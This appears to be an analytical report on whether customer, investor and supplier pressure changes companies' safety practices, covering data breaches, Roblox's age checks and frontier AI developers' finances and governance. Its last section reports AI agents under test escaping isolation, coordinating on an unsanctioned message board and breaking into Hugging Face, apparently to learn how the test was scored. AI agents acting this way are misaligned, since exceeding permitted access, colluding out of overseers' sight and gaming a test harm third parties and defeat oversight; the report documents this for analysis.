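Kamiya and colleagues compared companies that had lost financial information in an attack with similar companies that had not been attacked, over the three years before and after each attack. The attacked companies became 19 percentage points more likely to have a board that explicitly monitored risks across the whole firm. The difference was 29 points two years after the attack, so this change meets the duration test.

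Boards also gave their chief executives less reason to take risks by changing how they were paid. Total pay stayed about the same, but the proportion paid in bonuses fell by 5 percentage points and the proportion paid in stock options fell by 6.6 points. The proportion paid in restricted stock, which an executive must hold for some time before selling, rose by 10.4 points. Options reward risk-taking because they gain value if the share price rises but can't be worth less than zero. An executive who holds shares also loses money when a risk turns out badly.

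These changes followed an attack, but the fall in the share price may not have caused them. An attack also shows directors that their defences are weak, and it can bring lawsuits and angry customers. The evidence would be stronger if companies whose shares fell further also changed more. Even then, a risk committee does not by itself protect anyone's data.

Companies also had a financial reason to act before an attack. In about 150 attacks where Kamiya and colleagues knew how the board had treated risk, companies whose boards had paid attention to it lost about 4 percentage points less of their value. The statistical evidence is weak, but the result suggests investors distinguish bad luck from carelessness.

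Much of what companies do after a breach has nothing to do with security. *Hacking corporate reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2026) studied data breaches and 2,700 other events that damaged companies' reputations. Share prices fell by 1% to 1.5% around both kinds of event. After a breach, companies were 12 percentage points more likely to discuss IT security in their annual reports, according to a 2024 version of the study by Akey and colleagues. Breached companies also gave $700,000 to $1.49 million more to charity each year for four years, and their political action committees, which fund candidates, gave $100,000 to $250,000 more in the next election cycle.

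Akey and colleagues think this spending was meant to repair the company's reputation with the groups it most depends on. Companies with large government contracts increased their political donations the most, and companies raised wages only when the breach had exposed employees' records. Boycotted companies responded similarly, by advertising their good works. Charitable donations may restore a company's standing with its neighbours, but they don't help customers whose stolen bank details are being sold.

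### Roblox and the cost of age checks

Roblox lets people play games made by other users and chat while they play. Many of its users are children, and adults have used the chat to approach them. In January 2026 Roblox began requiring an age check, usually a face scan, before anyone could chat. People who skip the check can still play, but without chat the games are less sociable and probably less tempting to spend money on.

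In October 2025 Roblox's finance chief, Naveen Chopra, warned that growth would be harder in 2026, partly because of new safety policies. ChannelNews' *Roblox Tightens Safety Rules As User Growth Slows And Forecast Cut* reports that Chopra also said two very successful games had boosted the previous year. On 30 April 2026 Roblox cut its forecast of annual bookings, the money it takes from users, from at least $8.28 billion to at most $7.60 billion. It blamed the age checks, which had reduced its business more than expected, according to Quartz (2026). The shares fell about 21%.

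The company was still growing fast, with first-quarter bookings up 43% from a year earlier and daily users up 35%. Investors lowered the price because they now expected less growth. Part of the fall may therefore have been a correction, like the one that follows when a company admits to false accounts. Investors had been valuing growth that depended partly on lax checks, and they would have paid less for the shares all along if they had known how much proper checks would slow that growth.

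Roblox had introduced the age checks months before the fall, so the fall did not cause them. Regulators and lawsuits are a more likely cause. Several American states had sued the company over child safety in 2025, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, was questioning it about how it protected children. In its reply to Ofcom, Roblox acknowledged that children could get around the checks by using someone else's account or sharing a device with a sibling. It therefore looks for behaviour that doesn't fit a user's stated age, and may then require another check.

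### Harm or remedy?

Facebook's shares fell on news of a harm. A fall more than twice as large as Facebook's two-day loss followed when Roblox reported what a remedy, its age checks, had cost the company. Two cases are far too few to show how often investors react to harms or to remedies. But the larger reaction to the remedy is not surprising, because the age checks reduced Roblox's sales immediately and by an amount it could forecast. How much a company loses from a harm depends on whether customers leave and whether a court awards damages, and the victims bear much of the harm.

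The five tests give these results:

| Test | Companies with data breaches | Facebook, March 2018 | Roblox, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | About 1% on average, possibly less | About 8% in two days after adjusting for the market, recovered within eight weeks | About a fifth, on news of the remedy |
| Change | More oversight of risk by boards | New limits on outside apps | Age checks, already in place before the fall |
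| Cause | The attack or the fall; the studies cannot separate them | Mainly political and legal pressure | Probably regulators and lawsuits |
| Duration | At least two years | Required by order from 2019 | Too early to judge |
| Harm | Not measured | No good measure | No good measure yet |

Managers who expect a fall like Roblox's have a reason to delay or weaken a safety measure. A law that imposes the same measure on every competitor reduces this problem because it leaves users fewer unsafe alternatives. A controlling shareholder may also help, because someone with that power can ignore investors who want less safety, just as Zuckerberg could ignore advertisers who wanted more. Roblox's founder and chief executive, David Baszucki, held most of the votes when the company listed its shares in 2021.

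## Who pays frontier AI developers, and who can withdraw?

Frontier AI developers depend less on advertisers than social networks do, and more on business customers, subscribers and investors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, earns most of its money from companies that can leave at short notice. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, spends about twice what it earns, so losing investors could hurt it more than losing users. Google, Meta and SpaceX can fund AI from their other businesses. Founders hold most of the votes at all of these companies except OpenAI. Anthropic's largest suppliers also own shares in it.

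### What each developer lives on

Developers sell access to their models in two main ways. Individuals pay a monthly subscription for a chatbot. Businesses mostly connect their own software to a model and pay for the amount of text the model reads and writes.

| Developer | Source of money | Who could withdraw it | What leaving would cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Metered access for businesses, about 80% of revenue | Thousands of companies, though the five largest customers supply about 25% of revenue | Little for a simple task, more where Claude is built into their software |
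| OpenAI | Sales to businesses, about half of revenue | Companies and software developers | Much the same |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions, nearly half | About 100 million people | Little beyond habits and saved chats |
| OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT, about 2% | Tens of thousands of advertisers | Little, since they can advertise elsewhere |
| OpenAI | New investment, to cover its losses | A few large investors | Some of the value of shares they already own |
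| Google DeepMind | Profits of its parent company, Alphabet | Google's advertisers and cloud customers | A lot for anyone who depends on Google's search engine |
| Meta | Profits from advertising | Millions of advertisers | Lost sales, especially for small firms |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI and X | Rockets, satellite internet and share sales | Investors, and customers including the US government | A lot for launch customers, who have few alternatives |

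Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). OpenAI's was $10 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). The real gap is smaller because Anthropic counts its cloud partners' sales of Claude as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales (凤凰网, *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元*, 2026).

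OpenAI began selling advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in $1 billion a year, according to *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026). A month later, OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, so a complete advertiser boycott would have cost it only about 2% of its revenue. That share may well grow, because most of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay nothing and advertising is the obvious way to earn money from them.

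Punishing Google or Meta for unsafe AI would mean withdrawing from their other businesses. A company that stopped using Google's Gemini models would barely affect Alphabet, which made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising. Meta's AI work also depends on advertisers, whose 2020 boycott failed to hurt Facebook.

However, AI has increased these companies' need for outside money, which exposes them more directly to a fall in their share price. In June 2026 Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). SpaceX raised $85.7 billion that month by selling shares to the public, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). By October Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale, according to a headline published with KSL's *Who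 controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on Anthropic's governance. If Meta's share price fell 10% before such a sale, it would have to issue about 11% more shares to raise the same amount.

### Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026, shortly before it sold shares to the public. The prospectus is the most detailed public account so far of a frontier AI developer's customers.

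Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. About $13.1 billion of that came from businesses that paid by usage (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of their contracts allow them to reduce or stop their use of Claude with little or no notice.

Anthropic's revenue is also more concentrated than Facebook's. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of it in 2025 (McEachran, 2026, *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*). From January to September 2026 no customer supplied more than 10%, but the five largest together supplied about 25%, a larger share than Facebook's top 100 advertisers did in 2019. Those five could therefore do more damage to Anthropic than the 1,000 companies in the Stop Hate for Profit campaign did to Facebook, and they would be much easier to coordinate.

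The threat is more serious for Anthropic because it orders computing power years ahead. By November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, according to Rijo. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that about $70.7 billion of its commitments falls due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic owes much of this money no matter how little its customers use Claude.

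Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. If it had lost 10% of its revenue without cutting any costs, the loss would have been about $2.3 billion, or four times as large. It would have cut some costs, because it spent $5.0 billion that quarter on computing power under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than it pays under long-term contracts. A developer that is short of computing power can partly offset the loss of a customer by renting less of this expensive capacity.

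Anthropic could also survive a bad year. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*), and its November share sales brought in about $117 billion more. But its computing contracts assume rapid growth. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," the company wrote in the prospectus. It would therefore have trouble if customers stopped increasing their spending, even if none left.

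Anthropic is trying to reduce this risk by offering lower prices to customers who sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, which is less than two months' revenue at the third-quarter rate. As more customers sign, fewer will be able to leave quickly after a safety failure.

### How hard is it to switch models?

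Some large customers can already switch easily. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that investors have guessed Anthropic's two largest customers in 2025 were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both are coding tools that let users choose among models from several developers. If the guess is right, either could have moved a lot of work away from Claude without changing what it sold.

Other companies would find it harder. Redirecting software to another model may take minutes, but models respond differently to the same instructions, so the company has to test everything again. Its lawyers and security staff may also have to approve the new supplier. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, argues that the difficulty of switching protects Anthropic better than its models' lead on benchmarks does. Companies have built Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into the systems they use to test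 and release software and into their compliance procedures.

Customers who buy Claude through a cloud company can leave Anthropic more easily. Its cloud partners, Amazon and Google, offer other developers' models on the same platforms, so a customer can often try one without signing up with a new supplier. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026 came through these partners.

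Companies that use several models can also withdraw gradually, for example by moving a fifth of their work to a rival and waiting to see what happens. Gradual withdrawal is easy for the customer but, as Hirschman would have predicted, hard for Anthropic's managers to interpret.

So far, existing customers have mostly been buying more. In September 2026 Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much as before. Such rapid growth could hide many departures. If customers who supplied a tenth of the earlier revenue had left, the rest would have needed to increase their spending tenfold, instead of ninefold, to produce the same figure.

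### Do business buyers weigh safety?

Anthropic says in its prospectus that business customers' expectations make a safety lapse disproportionately costly. If so, it faces stronger market punishment than a social network does. But the statement is weak evidence of how customers behave, because companies list every plausible danger in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. Anthropic's includes about 94 pages of risks.

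There is little public evidence on how much weight companies give to safety when they choose a model. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* refers to surveys in which buyers reported persistent reliability and security problems. The surveys show that buyers notice these problems, but not that they reject a developer because of them.

Observers mostly attribute recent changes in sales to quality and price. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this mainly to customers finding its models less useful than before, compared with rivals' models. He also mentions problems with data retention for its Fable model. The Straits Times credits OpenAI's recovery in the same quarter to better models, aggressive price cuts and a focus on software agents. Axios reports that some companies were also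 looking for cheaper models. However, a customer who left over safety might not have said so publicly.

Business buyers have selfish reasons to want some kinds of safety. A bank does not want a chatbot to reveal its clients' details, and a software company does not want an AI agent to delete its database. They are in a similar position to Microsoft's customers in 2001. But if a criminal uses the same model to attack a hospital, the bank's chatbot works as well as before, so the bank has little reason to stop buying from the developer on behalf of an outsider like the hospital.

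Customers can also ask for better contract terms without leaving. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon might lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. The order came from the state, so it was not market punishment, but it shows that a powerful customer may leave because a developer has too many safety restrictions.

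### OpenAI's subscribers and investors

Chatbots have weak network effects, so a ChatGPT subscriber can leave much more easily than a Facebook user. She loses little except her saved chats and the habit of using the service.

Subscribers would have to leave in very large numbers to hurt OpenAI. Consumers supply about half of its revenue, almost all of it through subscriptions. If a tenth of subscribers cancelled, OpenAI would lose roughly $0.5 billion in revenue a quarter, which would increase its third-quarter operating loss of $10.9 billion by less than 5%.

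Free users have even less power. ChatGPT has about 1.1 billion of them, and each brings in less than a dollar of advertising revenue a year. OpenAI pays for the computing they use, so it might save money in the short run if some of them left.

Investors matter more because OpenAI needs their money to cover its costs. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company "remains far off from profitability". In November, OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. An investor who refuses to buy new shares leaves the company with less to spend, unlike one who sells existing shares, so an investor could make a safety practice a condition of the next investment.

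Investors also have a reason not to insist on safety. They are paying for expected growth, and they may value a company less when safety measures slow that growth, as Roblox's age checks showed. A loss of $0.5 billion a quarter is small compared with OpenAI's spending, but a fall in subscribers could still convince investors that $1.25 trillion was too high a price.

### Who holds the votes?

Investors who want safer conduct could vote for it instead of selling their shares, but at Anthropic the founders can outvote them. Through a joint company, the seven co-founders hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. Holders of the ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", according to the prospectus, as quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg,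 2026). The Class F share lapses if the number of founders in the joint company stays below three for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, the share's votes are split in proportion to the ordinary shareholders' votes.

The founders' votes elect only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The other four are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic created the trust to help balance profit against the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant in October, and its trustees choose their successors. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity.

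The trust's majority is less secure than it looks. The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one of its four seats and let Anthropic's employees vote on it, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). KSL reports that Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. The founders choose three directors and the trust freely chooses three, so the contested seat could decide who has a majority. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

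Neither the founders nor the trust depends on outside shareholders' votes, so both can ignore investors, whether those investors want more safety or less. Customers have no vote either, but they can switch to another provider.

Founders also control Anthropic's largest rivals, except OpenAI. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of the votes at Alphabet, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. Elon Musk controls SpaceX. Unlike Anthropic's founders, none of them shares the choice of directors with an independent trust.

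A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, under a restructuring completed in October 2025. An earlier episode showed that the right to appoint or dismiss people may not be enough to control the company. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Most of the directors who had removed him left. The employees had few formal powers over the board, but OpenAI could not have continued without them.

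### Suppliers that own part of their customer

Amazon and Google have the kind of power over Anthropic that Apple had over Tumblr. They rent computers to Anthropic and sell Claude to their own cloud customers, so either could seriously damage the company by stopping. In theory, they could require better safety testing before Anthropic releases each new model.

Amazon and Google would lose far more by cutting off Anthropic than Apple or Visa lost from their refusals. After Anthropic's share sales, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that the shares Amazon received from its convertible notes, which are loans that turned into a fixed number of shares, were alone worth about $152.8 billion at the offer price. If Amazon cut Anthropic off and the share price fell by 10%, Amazon would lose more than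 $15 billion on those shares. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $121 billion with Google's cloud business.

Chip makers have similar ties. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and Broadcom, bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering. Broadcom supplies computing equipment to Anthropic, offers to lend it money to pay for that equipment, and has now bought about $1 billion of its shares. If Broadcom acted against Anthropic, it would risk its sales, loans and investment.

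A supplier's threat to leave is more credible when machines are scarce. Anthropic has been paying much more for computing power at short notice, which suggests that they are. A supplier could probably rent the same machines to another developer, so it might lose little rent by leaving, although it would still have to get out of its contract.

Google, Microsoft and SpaceX rent computing power to Anthropic but also compete with it by selling their own AI models. If one of them stopped serving Anthropic and cited safety, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was worried about the public or trying to win Anthropic's customers. Anthropic could also complain that the refusal broke antitrust law.

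The suppliers' shares carry no general votes, so their influence comes mainly from their contracts, which give them rights over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner points out that having these rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure the company. The rights he describes concern payment and delivery, and none depends on how safely Anthropic behaves.

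## What have AI companies done when customers or investors turned on them?

AI companies have changed some of their rules when customers or an app store turned on them, but none has visibly lost enough business over safety to endanger the company. In January 2026 Elon Musk's xAI revised its Grok app after Apple threatened to remove it from the App Store over sexualised images of real people. In March OpenAI tightened a contract with the US military, days after users began uninstalling ChatGPT in large numbers. OpenAI did not visibly lose business after its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July. In November investors put $81.3 billion into Anthropic, weeks after it publicly discussed a serious safety incident.

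All the changes are less than a year old, so none can yet pass the duration test. The other four tests give these results:

| Test | ChatGPT and the Pentagon contract | Grok's sexualised images | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Small beside ChatGPT's growth | A credible threat from Apple | None visible |
| Change | New limits on domestic surveillance | Limits on altering pictures of real people | A later model shelved |
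| Cause | A public backlash, including departing users | Mainly governments on X, partly Apple for the app | Mainly the later model's own test results |
| Harm | Outsiders cannot check | Continued at least until June | No measure |

### A contract with the Pentagon

The ChatGPT boycott was about what customers may do with a model, not how the model behaves. Farrant reports in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that Anthropic, which had a US military contract worth up to $200 million, had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access to Claude because of concerns about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The talks broke down on 27 February 2026, and within hours OpenAI announced that it would supply models for classified military work.

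OpenAI published the original terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The Pentagon could use the models for "all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy required human control, or for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Both limits referred to existing law, so they added little protection where that law was weak.

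OpenAI argued that it had safeguards beyond the contract. The military would use its models only through the cloud, not on devices such as weapons. OpenAI would keep its own safety software running, and its engineers would work alongside the military's. The contract also referred to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it was signed, so later changes to those rules could not widen the government's rights.

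Critics pointed to data the government can buy. Commercial brokers sell location records, browsing histories and financial information, and the contract's phrase "private information" would have allowed such purchases, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI staff at first denied that there was a gap. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at the company, said the agreement did not permit the analysis of such bulk data, as quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*.

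### How many people left ChatGPT?

A campaign called QuitGPT organised the boycott. In the first week of March it claimed more than 2.5 million participants, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). That number equals about 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users at the time. It also includes people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared a post about the boycott.

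Many of the boycotters had joined before the contract existed. *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written just before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, already gives a figure of 1.2 million. If both figures are right, at most about half of the total joined because of the contract.

Even if all 2.5 million had been paying subscribers who cancelled, OpenAI would have lost only the equivalent of about 2.5% of the subscribers it had by the autumn and a little over 1% of its revenue. That revenue share is close to what the 2020 boycott cost Facebook for a month.

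The most widely quoted number from the boycott is larger, a 295% rise in US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app from Friday 27 February to Saturday 28 February, compared with an average daily change of 9% over the previous month (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). Lee, who works for the app analytics firm Sensor Tower, does not say how many people removed the app. Almost four times as many did so on Saturday as on Friday, but on an ordinary day very few people remove an app they use.

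ChatGPT may have lost only a small share of its American users. From 28 February to 3 March, uninstalls ran at about three times their usual level. If one American user in a thousand normally removes the app each day, 12 in a thousand would have removed it over those four days instead of 4, an extra loss of 0.8%. Some of them would have kept using ChatGPT's website, as many people kept using Facebook's website after deleting its app in 2018.

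Use of ChatGPT fell much less than uninstalls rose. Its daily users in the United States dropped 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but were only 2% below the previous week, so most of the drop was probably the usual weekend dip. Worldwide, daily use rose 3% on the Monday.

The anger lasted longer than a weekend. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that US uninstalls peaked in the week of 9 to 15 March, at roughly 200% above the app's average.

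### Claude's gain

Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store on 28 February. Its US downloads rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. The Friday rise suggests that people were rewarding Anthropic for its refusal as well as punishing OpenAI for taking its place.

Claude was already climbing the app rankings before the dispute peaked. It ranked 124th on 28 January, according to Lee, and 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements in early February, according to Fortune (2026). The advertisements mocked OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. Some people who downloaded Claude in March may therefore have been annoyed about advertising, or may simply have heard of Claude for the first time. But the last part of a climb to first place takes far more downloads than the earlier part, and it coincided with the contract.

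From 1 to 5 March, Americans downloaded Claude more often than ChatGPT. Huang reports that ChatGPT has led every day since, though by much less than before. Claude's share of the visits that AI chatbots send to other websites rose from 0.92% in January to 2.91% in March, then fell to 2.66% in April, according to TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* (2026), which uses data from the web analytics firm Statcounter.

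ChatGPT kept growing. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that the mobile app reached a billion monthly users in May and that the whole service was close to a billion weekly users by late July. The increase since early March was up to 100 million, about forty times the number of people QuitGPT claimed. OpenAI had missed its goal of reaching a billion by the end of 2025, but that was two months before the contract existed.

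ChatGPT's share of people using AI assistants fell below half for the first time in March, according to Sensor Tower (2026). The boycott is only one possible reason. Google was building its Gemini models into Android phones and its search engine. ARY News' *ChatGPT loses majority market share for first time as rivals grow* also mentions the new advertisements in ChatGPT and OpenAI's shift in focus towards business customers.

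One result suggests that Claude could be a substitute for ChatGPT. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) compared how long people spent in their usual chatbot during the 30 days before and after they downloaded a rival. In three of the four pairings, people spent more time in their usual chatbot after the download. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, who then spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT. There was no comparison group, and people who download a rival may already be losing interest in their usual chatbot. Still, most of the pressure on OpenAI depended on whether its users liked the alternative once they tried it.

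### What OpenAI amended

On Monday 2 March OpenAI announced changes to the contract, three days after reaching the agreement.

| Subject | Original terms | After 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Data bought from brokers | No mention | The ban extends to it |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | No exclusion in the published terms | They would need a new agreement |
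| Autonomous weapons | No use where law or policy requires human control | No new terms |

These are changes to a safety practice, because the contract's rules are meant to protect people from a use of the model. They also address the critics' most specific complaint, which was about purchased data. OpenAI made no new concessions on weapons, the campaign's other main concern. OpenAI said the Pentagon had assured it that the NSA was excluded, but that exclusion does not appear in the two clauses OpenAI published.

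The backlash almost certainly caused the amendment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, approached the Pentagon's head of research, Emil Michael, to rework the contract. Altman told employees that the company should not have rushed the announcement and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios. No law, court or regulator required the change. The government was the customer and wanted broad rights, so this case involved unusually little of the legal pressure that makes it hard to tell what caused the change in most of the others.

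It is harder to say how much the departing users contributed to the amendment. OpenAI could see uninstalls within hours, so it knew users were leaving before it acted. But critics of government surveillance and people inside the company were also objecting. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the original wording had "left legitimate questions unanswered", as quoted in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*. Altman attributed the change to the attention surveillance had received and did not mention lost subscribers. The worst week for uninstalls came after the amendment, so that week's losses cannot have caused it.

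Both sides gave up little in the concession. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", and OpenAI kept its contract to supply the Pentagon. In 2020, Facebook also conceded most readily where it had little to lose.

The new wording may protect Americans less than it seems to. It forbids "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so an agency might argue that it had gathered data on Americans only by accident while watching foreigners. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's changing explanations raised further doubts about how willing the company was to refuse the government anything. OpenAI replies that it can use its safety software to check how the military uses its models and could end the contract over a violation. Outsiders cannot check either claim because the work is classified.

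The amendment protects only Americans. Domestic surveillance threatened OpenAI's American customers, so they had a selfish reason to object as well as a principled one. People in a war zone lack the influence that customers have, and Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, named them among the biggest losers. The amendment also doesn't protect many of OpenAI's own customers. More than half of ChatGPT's active users write mostly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*.

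### Grok and the pictures of real people

In May 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photos of women to show them in bikinis or lingerie, and by late December this had become a trend. Grok posted the results publicly, and some of them showed children. At the trend's peak, Grok produced thousands of sexualised images an hour, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Just Raised $20 Billion*. Victims did not need an account with X or xAI, and many had none.

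Investors did not visibly react. On 6 January 2026 xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, against a target of $15 billion. Hinchliffe (2026) notes in *Investors are pouring money into Elon Musk's xAI* that the company had not yet brought the problem under control. Investors had probably agreed to provide most of the money before the scandal broke, so the raise does not prove that they were indifferent. But the scandal gave them a reason to pull out, and xAI still exceeded its target.

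X's first restriction was good for its revenue. From 9 January, only paying subscribers could get Grok to reply to them on X with altered images, and everyone else saw an invitation to subscribe. Non-subscribers could still make the same images for free elsewhere on X and in the Grok app.

Governments then acted quickly. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day. On 12 January Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X under Britain's Online Safety Act. California's attorney general announced a separate investigation on 14 January. Later that day X said that Grok would no longer alter pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

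The form of the restriction also suggests that governments caused it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), it relied partly on geo-blocking, which turns a feature off in particular countries. A company worried mainly about its customers would have had little reason to block a picture in one country and allow it in another. Reports suggested that the restriction was also incomplete, since people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear on 15 January. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access later that month, after X and xAI had introduced or promised further safeguards.

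Apple's threat concerned the Grok app, which was separate from X and still produced the images after the announcement of 14 January. In January Apple privately warned xAI that it would remove the app unless the images stopped, according to MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026). Apple rejected xAI's first revised version as inadequate and approved the second, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

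This is good evidence that a business partner changed a safety practice, because a named company set a condition and rejected an attempt to meet it. Musk had told X's advertisers to leave if they wanted to, but he could not replace the App Store.

But Apple was under political pressure itself. Three Democratic senators had urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok (Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). The threat became public only because Apple described it in a letter to the senators, which NBC News obtained in April, and Apple had a motive to look firm in that letter. Apple would probably have found the images embarrassing anyway, but nobody knows whether it would have threatened a large developer without the senators' interest.

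Apple could also act where some regulators could not, because an app store's rules can apply to a chatbot whether or not a law does. On 3 February, Ofcom had to explain the limits on how the Online Safety Act applies to AI chatbots.

None of this ended the harm. Some of xAI's changes were easy to get around, and in June people were still using Grok to make sexual images of others without consent. Grok's daily users in the US fell by 28.2% between April and June, according to Apptopia. But that fall began months after the scandal, and most of those who left were casual users, so it is weak evidence that users left because of the images.

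### Users who wanted an old model kept

Customers can also press a developer to keep something it wants to withdraw. When OpenAI moved to retire GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, users formed a movement called Keep4o to save it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified their demands. Some users wanted continued access, more time to move their work to another model, or an explanation. Others objected to people who called their attachment to the model irrational, and one defended the "meaningful bonds" that people had formed with it.

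The study counted a threat to cancel as a claim only if the writer also asked for something. This applies Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining) to individual posts. The results are therefore useful for understanding what users wanted, but not for estimating how many left.

The movement suggests that consumer pressure can reward companies for keeping harmful products on sale. Suppose a developer concludes that a model encourages unhealthy dependence and withdraws it. The customers most likely to protest or leave are those who depend on it most, the same people the withdrawal is meant to protect. A rival that still sells a similar model will gain them. Roblox faced the same difficulty when its age checks drove away business.

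Users can slow an AI company's growth when they dislike a replacement model. Complaints about GPT-5 slowed the growth of ChatGPT's weekly users after the model's release, according to IT之家's *消息称OpenAI ChatGPT周活用户即将破10亿，但较预期晚了半年* (2026), which cites the technology site The Information. The complaints were about the experience of using the model, not its safety. If they slowed growth more than the boycott over the Pentagon did, OpenAI has learned that disappointing users hurts its business more than alarming them does.

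### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident was a failure of the models themselves. OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

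OpenAI has not measurably lost customers or funding over the break-in. Its revenue rose nearly 50% in the quarter that began in July. ChatGPT grew from just under a billion weekly users in late July to 1.2 billion by the autumn. In November OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Some customers may have left or bought less than they had planned, but growth this fast would hide those losses.

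This is what one would expect from Karpoff's work on corporate misconduct. The victim, Hugging Face, was not relying on OpenAI's product when the attack happened. The agents were running in a test, so OpenAI's paying customers had no immediate reason to think their own service had become worse. Companies that used OpenAI's agents on their own systems might have been more worried, since an agent that breaks out of a test could also exceed its instructions at work. If they were, the effect was too small to see in OpenAI's sales.

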